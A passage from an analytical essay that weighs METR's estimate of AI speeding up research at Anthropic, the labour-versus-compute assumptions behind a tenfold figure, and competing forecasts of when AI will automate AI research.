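| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as much |
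| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

All four starting points are within the range METR considers possible, so tenfold is a central guess with a wide margin of error on either side.

The second step also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If the elasticity of substitution were 2 instead of 1, about six times as much labour would triple research output. If it were 0.5, no amount of labour could triple it. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a very low elasticity, unless agents have also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

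They may have done so. In the *TasteVal* test, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. If experiments at Anthropic became 2.3 times as informative, tripling output would take about four times as much labour instead of nine times. The choice between calling the difference labour and calling it better use of compute is partly a matter of definition, but it affects what a company should expect from adding more agents.

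Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain at about twelvefold. This agreement is weak support for the figure. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and warned that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately. Anthropic also reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity.

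Even so, if progress really has doubled and AI is the main cause, a large gain in labour is very likely. Cotra's most useful point is that a modest change in overall progress can come from a much larger change in how researchers work.

### More agents, faster agents or better sharing

METR measured the overall pace at Anthropic, and AI could have raised it in several ways. The company may be running more agents, its agents may work faster than people, or they may learn more from one another's results. The published evidence does not show how much each contributed. Cotra expresses the gain as an increase in speed, but the calculation would give the same answer if the gain had come from more agents or better sharing.

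Spending figures suggest that the amount of agent work has grown a great deal. Patel cites OpenAI data showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Greater numbers of agents therefore probably account for part of the recent speedup, although a sevenfold increase in spending does not mean seven times as much useful research.

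The gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers could mean that companies no longer publish their best methods, since publishing should have spread one company's gains to the others. It could also come from the measurement problems that METR describes, or from Anthropic having better agents.

A company could test how sharing affects the speed of research. It could give similar projects the same number of agents and the same compute, then choose at random which projects' agents could read the company's whole archive of experiments and which could read only their own project's. Agents with access to the whole archive might progress faster, or they might all pursue the same idea. The company could then repeat the test with more agents, or with the same agents on faster chips, to measure the effects of number and speed separately. It would need many projects for a clear result, but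 a company with thousands of agents could run them.

### How soon AI might take over the research

METR's assessment surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several forecasters have since moved their dates forward.

Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because of METR's result and partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

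Patel argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and current models have shown little sign of producing deep new questions. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, so a model that tries a huge number of combinations and connects ideas from different fields could be extremely valuable to them, even if it never produced a new theory.

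The NanoGPT results support part of this argument, since agents were good at combining methods. But the agents ran short of ideas when they had no new human records to follow. Patel's comparison also tends to understate how many more resources it takes to test a training method on the largest models than to check a proof.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at least as confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of its forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecasts share much of the uncertainty in METR's assessment.

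Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He and Besiroglu had argued in 2025 that more research alone would not be enough for explosive growth. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what has to be automated, since AI could replace AI researchers years before it replaced everyone else.

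The shorter forecasts also require progress to keep accelerating. Suppose that at the end of 2026, full automation of AI research was 14 years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would arrive around the end of 2033. For it to arrive by the end of 2027, progress would have to average 14 times the old pace. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.
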